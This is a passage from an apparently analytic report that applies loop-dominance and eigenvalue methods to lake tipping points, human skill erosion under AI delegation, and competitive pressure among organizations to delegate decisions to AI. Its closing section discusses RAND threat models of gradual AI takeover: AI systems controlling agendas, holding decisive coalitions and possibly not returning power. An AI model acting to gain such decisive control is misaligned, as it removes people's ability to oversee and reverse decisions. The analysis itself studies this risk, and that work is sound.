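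Ives (2019), in *Assessing Ecological Resilience to Human Induced Environmental Change in Shallow Lakes*, tested five indicators on Loch Leven, a Scottish lake that averages 3.9 meters deep. The indicators were standard deviation, autocorrelation, the rate of return after a disturbance, and the skewness and kurtosis of the data, which describe the shape of its distribution. The data were 26 records covering about 45 years, including water chemistry, algae, animals and birds. Ives defined a tipping point as a statistically significant change from a stable level to a rising or falling trend, and found nine that were suitable for the test.

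Each indicator is calculated over a moving window of past data. Ives tried six window lengths. The longer ones could not cover the earliest tipping points, so each indicator had 37 chances to give a warning.

| Indicator | Warnings before a tipping point (of 37) | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| Kurtosis | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Skewness | 9 | 28 | 13 |
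| Autocorrelation | 8 | 29 | 4 |
| Return rate | 3 | 34 | 5 |
| At least one of the five | 26 | 11 | 47 in total |

Return rate, the most direct measure of slow recovery, did worst. The five indicators together caught 70 percent of the tipping points but also gave 47 false alarms. Changing the window length made less difference than adding indicators. Ives doubts that the indicators are reliable enough for managing lakes. The test also didn't estimate how many correct warnings would occur by chance, and with five indicators there would probably be some.

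The indicators may be better than these results suggest, because many of the nine tipping points may not have been the kind preceded by slower recovery. Three were in the numbers of cormorants and greylag geese, and Ives notes that migratory birds may decline because of conditions elsewhere. A sudden shock can also push a system over a basin boundary without its recovery slowing first. Some records had only one value a year, which may be too few to reveal slower recovery. The indicators have done better on simulated data. Carpenter and Brock, for example, found that variance rose years before a simulated lake flipped.

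## One person's skill and reliance on AI

Ecologists understood the tipping points of shallow lakes before anyone applied loop analysis to them. Delegation to AI has no comparable record, but Huang and Vishnoi (2026) prove that a basin boundary exists in their model of it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* describes a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, such as a student with weekly math problems, and hands some of them to an AI system.

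The model has two stocks, the person's skill (S) and the share of tasks that the person delegates (D). Both run from 0 to 1. The AI's skill (A) uses the same scale and stays constant. The equations are

change in skill = S(1 − S) × [(1 − D)(1 − S) − d·D·S]

change in delegation = k·D(1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

People practice on the tasks they keep, which are a share 1 − D of the total. They learn from their mistakes, so they improve more slowly as they approach perfect skill. They get no practice from the tasks they delegate, and their skill decays with strength d. In the second equation, (1 − S)² is the person's average error and (1 − A)² is the AI's. Delegation grows when the AI's error is smaller and shrinks when the person's is smaller, and k sets how quickly the person adapts. The factors S(1 − S) and D(1 − D) keep both stocks between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors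 for mathematical convenience and do not present them as findings about how people learn.

The two equations form a reinforcing loop. Someone who delegates more gets less practice and loses skill, so the AI's work looks better by comparison and the person delegates more. The loop can also run the other way, with more practice building skill and reducing delegation.

### Two outcomes and the line between them

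Huang and Vishnoi mostly use an AI skill of 0.5, a decay strength of 2 and an adaptation speed of 3. If delegation never changed, a person's skill would settle at (1 − D)/(1 − D + d·D) wherever it started, where D is the share of tasks delegated and d is the decay strength. With d = 2, skill would settle at 0.54 for someone who always delegated 30 percent of tasks and at 0.67 for someone who always delegated 20 percent.

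When delegation responds to performance, the person ends up either with perfect skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation. A saddle point lies between these outcomes. It is an equilibrium that the system approaches from some directions and moves away from in others. At the saddle point, the person's skill equals the AI's, and delegation is (1 − A)/(1 − A + d·A). With the default values, skill is 0.5 and delegation is one third.

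The basin boundary consists of all the starting points from which the system settles at the saddle point. Huang and Vishnoi prove that these points form a single curve. Their proof relies on the fact that if one person starts with no more skill than another and delegates at least as much, this remains true over time. Starting with more delegation therefore never helps a person reach the high-skill outcome. The boundary rises with skill because more skilled people can delegate more and still recover.

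Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.4, where the boundary lies at a delegation of about 0.24. One starts by delegating 20 percent of tasks and the other 30 percent. The figures for these two people, and the loop calculations that follow, were worked out for this report from the published equations.

At first, skill and delegation rise for both people. The person who starts at 20 percent catches up with the AI after about 2 time units, when delegation has reached 25 percent, and then delegates less and less. The person who starts at 30 percent never catches up. Their skill peaks at 0.43 after about 1.7 time units, then falls toward zero while delegation approaches 100 percent. The time unit has no fixed length because Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real people.

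Delegation helps both people at first. With 30 percent of tasks delegated, the average error is 0.33, compared with 0.36 for someone of the same skill who works alone. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that everyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than they would have without it. In the example, this happens within 0.74 time units. With an AI skill of 0.9, the benefit could last up to 10.9 time units, so better AI can hide the loss for longer.

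Better AI also lowers the boundary. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the boundary for a person with a skill of 0.4 falls from 0.24 to about 0.16, and the person who starts by delegating 20 percent now loses all skill.

### The loops at the saddle point

The first step, as in the factory model, is to find the sensitivities. At the saddle point, they are as follows.

| | One more unit of skill | One more unit of delegation |
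|---|---|---|
| Change in skill | −0.333 | −0.375 |
| Change in delegation | −0.667 | 0 |

The practice loop runs from skill back to skill and is balancing, with a gain of −0.333. The skill–delegation loop runs through both stocks, and its gain is (−0.375) × (−0.667), or +0.25. Delegation also feeds back on itself, because the factor D(1 − D) makes it change faster at middling levels, but this loop has zero gain at the saddle point.

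The formula for the factory's eigenvalues also applies here and gives 0.36 and −0.69. The system approaches the saddle point along the direction of the negative eigenvalue and leaves along the direction of the positive one. Near the saddle point, a small distance from the boundary therefore doubles about every 1.9 time units.

The positive eigenvalue has an elasticity of 0.66 to the skill–delegation loop and −0.32 to the practice loop. Making the skill–delegation loop one percent stronger therefore moves people away from the boundary 0.66 percent faster, while a stronger practice loop slows them down. These elasticities reasonably describe what causes the split, because without the skill–delegation loop there would be no positive eigenvalue and skill would settle at one level, as it does when delegation is fixed.

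A person who adapts one percent faster has a skill–delegation loop that is exactly one percent stronger at the saddle point, whether they are more or less skilled than the AI. The stronger loop puts more people at risk only in the less skilled group. Huang and Vishnoi prove that faster adaptation lowers the boundary for this group, so more of them end up in the low-skill outcome. It raises the boundary for people more skilled than the AI, because they notice the AI's mistakes and stop delegating sooner.

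The elasticities are undefined at the two final outcomes because each has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The eigenvalue is zero because skill changes more and more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1.

### Loop scores on both sides of the boundary

Loops That Matter can be applied at any moment, including at the two starting points. Under the revised formula of Schoenberg and colleagues, the score of a loop that passes through two stocks is

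loop gain ÷ (|acceleration ÷ speed| of one stock × |acceleration ÷ speed| of the other)

For a loop around a single stock, the modeller divides by that stock's ratio alone. When the person starts with 20 percent of tasks delegated, the skill–delegation loop accounts for 45 percent of the total, the practice loop for 34 percent and delegation's own loop for 21 percent. Starting with 30 percent delegated, the shares are 56, 21 and 24 percent respectively. The skill–delegation loop has the largest share in both cases, although one person ends up with perfect skill and the other with none.

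The share differs a little between them, and only the second passes the 50 percent mark for dominance. The table shows whether this mark could serve as a warning. All the starting points have a skill of 0.4.

| AI skill | Share of tasks delegated at the start | Share of the skill–delegation loop | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 45% | High skill |
| 0.50 | 23% | 49% | High skill |
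| 0.50 | 25% | 51% | Low skill |
| 0.50 | 30% | 56% | Low skill |
| 0.55 | 20% | 46% | Low skill |

The 50 percent mark works well in the first four rows only by coincidence. In the last row, a slightly better AI reverses the outcome for the person who delegates 20 percent, but the loop's share rises by only one percentage point and stays below half.

Using the reinforcing loop's dominance to predict the outcome leads to larger errors when the adaptation speed changes. The speed doesn't move the saddle point, but it changes the loop's share of the total nearby. As the system approaches the saddle point along the boundary, the share tends toward 33 percent for an adaptation speed of 1, 52 percent for a speed of 3 and 70 percent for a speed of 10. A person could therefore be heading for the low-skill outcome when adaptation is slow and the loop accounts for only a third of the total, or for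 perfect skill when adaptation is fast and the loop clearly dominates.

Loop scores do not show where the boundary is because they depend only on the system's loop gains and on how fast its stocks are moving and accelerating at one moment. These quantities change gradually from one starting point to the next, even across the boundary. The long-run outcome depends on the whole path that follows, and two paths that start close together can end far apart.

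In the one-stock model of the overloaded organization, the basin boundary was an equilibrium, so a modeller could find it from the net flow alone. With two stocks, the boundary is a curve, and both stocks are changing at every point on it except the saddle point. For example, at a skill of 0.4 and a delegation of 0.24, right next to the boundary, skill and delegation are both rising by about 0.06 per time unit, and a modeller couldn't tell from these rates that the boundary is there.

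Eigenvalues have the same problem away from the saddle point. The larger eigenvalue is about 0.47 at both of the original starting points.

Loop scores can also be misleading later. When the second person's skill reaches its maximum of 0.43, it briefly stops changing, so every loop that passes through skill has a score of zero. The skill–delegation loop therefore seems to have no influence just as it turns learning into decline. Its share rises above 60 percent again soon afterward.

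Ford's test of switching off a loop is better at identifying the cause. Freezing delegation at 30 percent stops the collapse and lets skill settle at 0.54, so the skill–delegation loop must cause the collapse. Freezing it at 20 percent stops the person from reaching perfect skill, so the loop causes that success as well. To find the boundary between the two outcomes, however, a modeller has to simulate many starting points or trace it backward from the saddle point.

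Eigenvalue analysis can help trace the boundary. The eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue gives the boundary's slope at the saddle point, which is 0.96. A straight line with this slope puts the boundary at 0.237 for a skill of 0.4, compared with the actual value of 0.238. Huang and Vishnoi combine this line with two curves for the regions near the corners into an approximate formula for the whole boundary. Modellers who use eigenvalues to rank loops usually focus on the mode that grows, but here the mode that decays shows where the boundary is.

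### How far to trust the model

Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of their model, and nearly all had two outcomes with a boundary between them. For example, they added random noise to people's comparisons between their own work and the AI's, gave people two skills instead of one, and let people learn from the AI's answers. Learning from the answers raises the skill of people who delegate everything. If this learning is as strong as the decay, they end up with half the AI's skill instead of none. The boundary disappears only when the AI's performance depends entirely on the skill of the person using it, because then the AI is never better than that person.

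The model assumes that without AI everyone eventually reaches perfect skill, so no AI with a skill below 1 can be better in the long run. This assumption may be plausible for school math but not for tasks where AI systems already outperform the best people. For those tasks, A would be at its maximum, delegation would never fall, and everyone who started to delegate would end up in the low-skill outcome. The model would correctly describe the loss of skill, but people would not do worse work as a result.

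The model also assumes that people know how good their own work is. Rinta-Kahila (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, built a causal loop model from a case study of automation in accounting and found that neither workers nor managers may notice the erosion of skill. In this account, reliance on automation makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to the work, make less effort to stay competent and check results less. People who do not notice that they are getting worse have no reason to delegate more because of it, which would weaken Huang and Vishnoi's loop, but they also have no reason to stop delegating.

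Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the model's parameters from records of delegated tasks and people's errors, but their example uses invented data. In it, a person's delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent over four rounds of 50 tasks while skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. From these figures, they estimate a decay strength of 2.38 and an adaptation speed of 4.59. They conclude that the person was already above the boundary in the first round.

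The model predicts that, in real data, people above the estimated boundary will delegate more and more and people below it will delegate less. Requiring a period of independent practice should move some people near the boundary from one group to the other, and better AI should lower the boundary. If none of this happened, the model would be wrong.

Such a study would need to follow a comparison group of people who never used AI for the task. Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that taking the AI away and testing people shows what they can do now, but not what they would have learned without it.

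The model can also be used to compare policies. If teachers detected 20 percent of AI-written work and penalized it as Huang and Vishnoi suppose, an AI with a skill of 0.5 would be only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.45. The boundary would rise, and some people who would otherwise have lost their skill would keep it. The penalty acts from outside the loops, as nutrient limits do for a lake.

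### A similar model fitted to data

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply a similar model to whole populations and compare it with data. In the notation used above, their equations are

change in skill = α(S + 0.01)(1 − S)(1 − D) − β·S·D

change in delegation = D(1 − D) × [γ(A − S) + δ·D]

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and γ the sensitivity to the difference between the AI's skill and people's own. The 0.01 allows people with no skill to start learning again. The last term is new and represents social pressure. People delegate more when others do, so this term adds a reinforcing loop from delegation back to itself.

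The social pressure loop changes the result of the eigenvalue analysis. With Park and colleagues' baseline values and an AI skill of 0.9, the saddle point lies at a skill of 0.96 and a delegation of 0.06. By the author's own calculation, the positive eigenvalue there has an elasticity of 0.65 to the social pressure loop, 0.24 to the skill–delegation loop and −0.13 to the practice loop. Both models therefore predict a split between high and low skill, but imitation matters most in Park and colleagues' model and loss of skill matters most in the other. Measuring how strongly people copy one another would help decide between them.

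Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from four studies of people who relied on a tool.

| Skill | Tool | Loss | Time | Estimated speed of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance in math | GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Detection of precancerous growths by endoscopists | AI-assisted colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Spatial memory | GPS navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
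| Pilots' situational awareness | Autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

These are striking losses, and the first two come from AI itself. But they are not evidence for the model, because the formula

β = −ln(1 − loss) ÷ time

gives a value of β that reproduces any loss exactly. It also ignores learning and assumes that delegation stays constant, which leaves out the feedback between skill and delegation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one parameter to one observation has no degrees of freedom, which means that the fit cannot fail. They see value in the fact that the same equations work in four different areas, but an equation that can fit any loss will work in every area.

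Park and colleagues also inferred two of the losses from data that don't measure how much skill people lost. For pilots, they treat the share who failed a simulator task as an average loss of 38 percent, reasoning that almost all of the pilots could do the task before. For GPS, they consider a correlation of −0.68 between people's GPS use and their spatial memory consistent with a loss of about 30 percent.

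Park and colleagues also compared the model with 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. With only three parameters, the model explains 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores. Two simpler models explain slightly more, 96.1 and 98.1 percent, but need 16 and 30 parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes additional parameters and for which lower is better, their model scores 521, against 547 and 541 for the other two.

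The main problem is that Park and colleagues use the share of people on the internet as a proxy for delegation. That share ranged from 2 percent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 percent in Sweden in 2022, but people can use the internet without handing math problems to a machine. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hardly any of the scores could reflect it. Many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and Park and colleagues agree that their data cannot establish a cause.

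The comparison also tests only the first equation, because it takes delegation from the data instead of from the model. This breaks the loop between skill and delegation, so even a perfect fit cannot show that the loop exists or that there are two outcomes with a boundary between them.

Even the good fit may come mostly from the starting scores. Scores differ much more between countries than they change within one, and three parameters shared by all countries cannot explain why some started far ahead of others. The model presumably starts each country at its actual first score, in which case much of the R² comes from differences between countries that were inputs to the model. Counting the 15 starting values as parameters, as Park and colleagues do for the simpler models, would raise the BIC by about 69, to roughly 590, the worst of the three models.

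### A threshold at 0.85 or at 1

Park and colleagues' main claim is that people's skill collapses above a critical level of AI skill. In their deterministic equations, the high-skill outcome is stable for any AI skill below 1. At 1, it merges with the saddle point in a bifurcation and becomes unstable. But in a noisy simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, the collapse happens at a lower AI skill. People's average skill stays above 0.8 when AI skill is below 0.8, then falls to 0.59 at 0.85, 0.16 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold where this curve is steepest, at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 with other parameter values.

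Park and colleagues explain the gap between 0.85 and 1 by noise, which pushes some people across the basin boundary before the bifurcation. Noise may be part of the explanation, but the starting point matters too. Everyone in the simulation starts with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. By the author's own calculation, the published equations without noise lead from that starting point to high skill if the AI's skill is 0.7 and to collapse if it is 0.8. The exact values are not comparable with the simulation, which also limits the range of tasks AI can do and includes occasional AI failures. But the calculation shows that a threshold below 1 can occur without noise, because better AI moves the boundary until it passes the starting point. Park and colleagues' supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 for both the noisy and the deterministic versions, which is hard to reconcile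 with an explanation based on noise alone.

The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on the people in the simulation. A population that started with more skill or less delegation would reach its threshold at a higher AI skill. Park and colleagues varied five parameters to test how stable the threshold was, but they did not vary starting skill or delegation.

One estimate of AI skill divides each system's score on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam) by the score of human experts and caps the result at 1. The average rises from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, both from March 2023, and to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 from April 2025. On this measure, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

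GPT-4 already reached the maximum score on the medical exam, and GPT-4.1 did so on general knowledge. AI systems have improved greatly since, but the measure can barely rise further because the scores are capped. It places every current system at or just below 1, where the high-skill outcome disappears in the model, so it cannot distinguish an AI that passes exams from one that can do a professional's whole job. Park and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate real competence and treat their values as upper limits.

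### Recovery and practice

Park and colleagues also argue that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and their supplement says that going from zero skill to 0.5 without AI takes about 2,000 time units. But solving their equation with the same values gives only about 92 time units. Recovery is very slow at first but speeds up as people regain some skill to build on. For comparison, full delegation reduces skill from 1 to 0.1 in about 77 time units.

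In this model, people can regain their skill about as fast as they lost it if the AI is taken away. They remain reliant because the AI is still available and better than they are, and they go back to delegating as soon as they have the choice. Policies that secure time for practice would therefore be more useful than the claim of irreversibility suggests.

Park and colleagues simulated two kinds of forced practice with an AI skill of 0.9. Average skill ends at 0.13 if the AI is always available and at 0.35 if it is unavailable 25 percent of the time. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises skill from 0.16 to 0.31. That is 92 percent more skill, as the paper reports, but still less than a third of full skill. People need to do 40 percent of tasks without AI to keep slightly more than half of full skill.

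These results depend on the same untested equation for delegation. The study of math students gives some independent support for practice, because students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not lose skill as the others did. Park and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence of a basin boundary, but those students avoided a loss rather than recovering from one. The result shows that the kind of help matters, which a model with a single smooth decline would also predict.

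### Loop analyses of delegation

A search in December 2026 found no published study that applies a formal loop dominance method to delegation to AI. Several researchers have described the loops. Eliav reviews evidence for each link between delegation, lost practice and declining ability, and Rinta-Kahila includes complacency as well as skill in a causal loop model. Neither calculates the loops' relative strength.

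In simulations of AI at work, Hong, Liu and Wang predict three possible equilibria, which they call empowerment, overload and control. They write that China's AI policies and market demand for new skills have accelerated the "dominance" of a reinforcing cycle, and that national strategies could strengthen it by requiring people to upgrade their skills. A reinforcing loop can build skill as well as erode it. Testing their claim about dominance would require comparing the cycle's strength with that of the loops that lead to overload and control.

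The most closely related system dynamics model is in *When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a 2026 study of firms adopting generative AI. Directors want quick results from AI, and investors favor companies that delegate work to AI agents and similar systems. A firm in the model divides limited resources between understanding its tasks well enough to delegate them and making delegation easier. If it expands delegation too fast, risks build up and management tightens controls. Unlike the two models above, this one distinguishes between attempted delegation, the resulting use of AI, and the work that AI does well. A rise in attempted delegation could look like a self-reinforcing takeover even if little of the work was successfully delegated.

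## Rival organizations under competitive pressure to delegate

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person delegates when the AI does the task better. An organization may also delegate because its rivals have done so and are taking its customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure in words, but a model with one stock is enough to calculate where the pressure would overwhelm the forces that restrain it. The model below is illustrative, its numbers do not come from data, and the calculations are the author's own.

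The stock x is the share of organizations that delegate key decisions to AI. Its equation is

change in x = x(1 − x)(c·x − s)

The last factor, c·x − s, is the advantage of delegating. Organizations that leave decisions to people lose c·x to rivals that delegate, so their losses grow as delegation spreads. Organizations that delegate lose s to errors, liability and oversight. The other two factors, x and 1 − x, describe copying, which requires some organizations that already delegate and others that do not yet.

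Evolutionary game theorists call this form the replicator equation. A strategy spreads when it does better than the population average. How well it does can depend on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection and have used to explain animal conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists frequency-dependent selection among the ideas that might help explain how AI agents evolve, but leaves open which of those ideas need adapting.

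### A tipping point at one half

With c = 1 and s = 0.5, delegating pays only if more than half of the organizations do it.

| Share delegating | Advantage of delegating | Change in share per time unit | Slope of net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4 | −0.036 | −0.23 |
| 20% | −0.3 | −0.048 | −0.02 |
| 30% | −0.2 | −0.042 | +0.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 70% | +0.2 | +0.042 | +0.13 |
| 80% | +0.3 | +0.048 | −0.02 |
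| 90% | +0.4 | +0.036 | −0.23 |

Delegation has two stable outcomes, none and full, with a tipping point at 50 percent. Reinforcing feedback dominates from about 21 to 79 percent, where the rate of change in delegation rises with the level of delegation. Between 21 and 50 percent, this feedback shrinks delegation, because each organization that takes its decisions back eases the pressure on the others. The takeover begins only above 50 percent, so a regulator would be wrong to treat the shift in dominance at 21 percent as its start, and the shift at 79 percent comes long after it has begun.

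Ranking the loops does not help either. The model has three. In the competition loop, more delegation puts more pressure on the holdouts. In the copying loop, more delegating organizations means more examples to learn from, good or bad. In the saturation loop, more delegation leaves fewer organizations to persuade. Their gains are

competition: c·x(1 − x)

copying: (1 − x)(c·x − s)

saturation: −x(c·x − s)

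The gains are 0.24, −0.06 and 0.04 at a share of 40 percent, and 0.24, 0.04 and −0.06 at 60 percent. The competition loop accounts for 71 percent of their combined magnitude in both cases, but delegation dies out when the share starts at 40 percent and becomes universal when it starts at 60 percent.

### When oversight weakens

The cost s is unlikely to stay constant. As more organizations delegate, there may be fewer people who can spot errors, and courts and customers may come to accept errors that once led to lawsuits. If s falls in proportion, so that s = 0.5(1 − x), the advantage of delegating becomes 1.5x − 0.5, and the tipping point drops from one half to one third.

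Now suppose that 40 percent of organizations delegate at the start. Under the same competitive pressure, delegation falls to 10 percent after about 7.5 time units if oversight stays constant, but passes 90 percent after about 6.6 time units if oversight weakens.

The equation with weakening oversight is the same as one with s fixed at 0.5 and c equal to 1.5. Even a complete record of how delegation spread would therefore not show whether weaker oversight or fiercer competition caused it. The remedies differ, since stricter liability would address weaker oversight and an agreement among rivals would address fiercer competition.

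### A tipping point that moves

The tipping point is at s/c, whether c or s changes. The table shows the tipping point for four values of this ratio, along with the range in which reinforcing feedback dominates.

| s/c | Tipping point | Range in which reinforcing feedback dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 29% to 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 15% to 74% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% to 68% |

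The outcome without delegation disappears only when s reaches zero, because the tipping point then merges with it in a bifurcation. As long as s is positive, a small enough share of delegating organizations will shrink, however large c becomes. Full delegation becomes unstable if s rises to c.

A rise in competitive pressure, c, is hard to detect in advance because the eigenvalue near zero delegation is −s, which does not depend on c. A handful of organizations that experiment with delegation will abandon it just as quickly whether c puts the tipping point at 10 percent or 50 percent. Indicators based on slower recovery would therefore miss a rise in c, although they could detect a fall in s.

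The tipping point can also catch up with a system that is moving away from it. Suppose again that 40 percent of organizations delegate and s is 0.5, but better AI raises c from 1 by 0.1 per time unit. Delegation first declines, as it would under constant pressure, but the tipping point falls faster and reaches the declining share after about five time units, at 34 percent. Delegation then grows, returning to 40 percent at about time 8 and passing 90 percent before time 12. If c rises only half as fast, the tipping point never catches up and delegation dies out. The outcome here therefore depends on how fast AI improves, even though neither stable state disappears.

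Park and colleagues' equation for delegation has the same form if people's skill stays fixed. Social pressure takes the place of c, and s is people's lead over the AI multiplied by their sensitivity to that lead. Better AI therefore lowers s directly, and s reaches zero when the AI catches up. They treat AI skill as constant within each run, but acknowledge that letting it grow would create a "moving-threshold problem" and probably speed up the move to dependence.

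A sudden wave of delegation can happen without feedback. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), an organization assigns each task to minimize risk-adjusted cost, and it switches the whole task to AI as soon as AI becomes cheaper than a worker. The switch is abrupt because the model has linear costs, and nonlinear costs can make it gradual. If many similar organizations face the same falling price, they may all switch within a short time without influencing one another.

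### Why loop scores leave out AI progress

In the example with rising pressure, better AI causes the reversal, but Loops That Matter gives it no score because, like expected demand in the factory model, it belongs to no loop. The loops' percentages add up to 100 without it.

The scores therefore look stable as the threshold is crossed. At a share of 40 percent, the competition loop accounts for 71 percent of the total when c is 1 and 78 percent when c is 1.5, with the copying loop second and the saturation loop third in both cases. Yet delegation is shrinking in the first case and growing in the second. The two smaller loops do change sign, but only when delegating becomes advantageous, so they give no earlier signal than the change in direction itself.

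Eigenvalue elasticities have the same limitation. A modeller can recalculate them for each value of c, and they will correctly describe how each loop affects the system at that value, but they don't show what changed c.

Loop impact can include the missing cause. Differentiating the net flow gives one term for the loops and another for the change in c. Dividing both by the speed of the stock gives

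acceleration ÷ speed = slope of net flow + x²(1 − x) × (change in c) ÷ (change in x)

At the start of the example, the loops contribute +0.22 per time unit, which alone would make the decline accelerate. The rise in c contributes −0.40, so the decline slows instead. By time 8, when delegation is growing, the loops contribute 0.47 and the rise in c only 0.19. AI progress started the takeover, and the loops later became the larger contributor. An analyst who looked only at time 8 would attribute the takeover to competition among the organizations.

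The modeller could instead bring AI progress into the model. Suppose that organizations that delegate pay AI developers, who spend the money on better systems, so that c rises by 0.25x per time unit. The initial rate is 0.1, as before. Delegation bottoms out at about 32 percent near time 6.6 and then takes off, so the history is similar but later. Now c is a second stock, and a reinforcing loop runs from delegation to better AI and back. Loops That Matter would give this loop a score. Whether the method can find the driver thus depends on whether delegation pays for progress. If developers would have made the same progress anyway, with investors' money for example, the loop does not exist and its score would be misleading.

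### What evolutionary models add

Several researchers have used game theory to study how delegation spreads. Their results depend mainly on what kind of game they assume organizations or people are playing.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, starts with individuals who decide how carefully to check an AI's output. People who care most about how much work they complete tend to stop checking, because fluent answers look reliable and checking takes effort. Others learn from errors and check when the stakes are high. Hila argues that if people settle on their habits without communicating, unverified delegation can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not checking but everyone suffers as shared standards of knowledge decline.

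A prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point of the kind described above. If skipping the checks is better for each organization whatever the others do, then s is already zero or negative, and unverified delegation spreads from any starting point above zero. Hila proposes that institutions set norms that commit people to checking. In the competition model, such a norm would have to make s positive to create a stable outcome without delegation, and raise s above c·x to move organizations toward that outcome. With c = 1, a penalty that raised s to 0.5 would stop delegation from spreading if 20 percent of organizations had adopted it, but would not reverse it at 90 percent.

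The same issue arises in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates 512 users who copy the AI assistants of more successful users. The paper assumes minimal supervision because checking every decision would be impractical or expensive. This is a reasonable way to study which assistants would spread, but it excludes most of what s represents. The population keeps fluctuating around a preferred region and does not settle on a single strategy.

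Restrictions on AI can also be a competitive advantage. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, respond to Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that AI systems without strict moral constraints may outcompete those with them. In their model, pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same. Each person chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and the other side sees the choice. An AI that cannot defect makes its user's promise to cooperate credible, so it brings about cooperation that private good intentions could not.

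The success of restricted AI undermines itself because selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and exploit those who have given up the option to cheat. The selfish earn more, so their share of the population grows and the demand for restricted AI disappears. In this report's own calculation from the model's payoffs, cheating a cooperator earns 5, mutual cooperation earns 3 each, mutual cheating earns 1 each, and being cheated earns 0. Cooperative people also feel a bonus of 3 when both sides cooperate. Without AI, cooperation needs at least half the population to be of the cooperative type. With restricted AI available, people adopt it as long as more than a sixth are. If the cooperative share starts at 40 percent, the AI makes cooperation possible, and selection then drives that share down toward a sixth.

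Ao and Wu's result is a balancing loop that removes a restraint, but it also suggests a remedy. If people can refuse to deal with users of unrestricted AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts restricted AI and nobody gains from being selfish. Other equilibria still favor the selfish, so the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. A restricted AI that occasionally cheats makes things worse in the long run, because it is attractive to adopt even when few cooperative people remain, and selection against cooperative people then goes further.

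Delegation may also be good for the group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups did better when participants chose or programmed an agent to play for them, probably because participants could not then change course in reaction to others' moves. In one evolutionary model of this game, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial strategy in the long run. If competition between organizations resembles this game, a dominant reinforcing loop toward delegation would be welcome. The strengths of the loops do not show whether that loop's dominance is harmful or helpful.

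The agents in these experiments were simple and constrained, however. The gains were unequal, and most participants said afterward that they would rather play themselves than delegate. This preference would add to s even if delegation worked well. In other experiments, people who delegated were more likely to behave dishonestly.

Harm may also appear only when many use AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models an electrical grid in which AI could make the system less efficient if enough players used it, their choices were unconstrained, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. Early users' good experience could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of widespread use.

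### Counting who can decide

These models follow how many people or organizations delegate. In a paper for the American research organization RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead propose measuring who can still determine the outcome of a decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end this power.

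A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three members. If an AI system takes one seat, four of these coalitions consist only of people. If AI systems take two seats, only one does. If they take three, the remaining people cannot decide without an AI system, and the AI systems can decide without any person.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Replacing people on the committee with AI systems, which they call AI enfranchisement, would change only who belongs to them. Shrinking the committee to three people, which they call human disenfranchisement, would reduce the smallest decisive group from three to two. In a third route, agenda control, AI systems decide which options reach the people who vote, which a count of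 committee seats would not reveal. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this as the most subtle route because people would not know which options they had lost.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state. This is useful, but a society far from the end state may be close to a tipping point or already past it. In the competition model with a tipping point of 50 percent, a society where 55 percent of organizations delegate will reach full delegation unless something changes. Boudreaux thinks the end state is irreversible because AI systems might not return power, people might lack the skills to take it back, and removing the systems would be costly. All three obstacles could arise much earlier.

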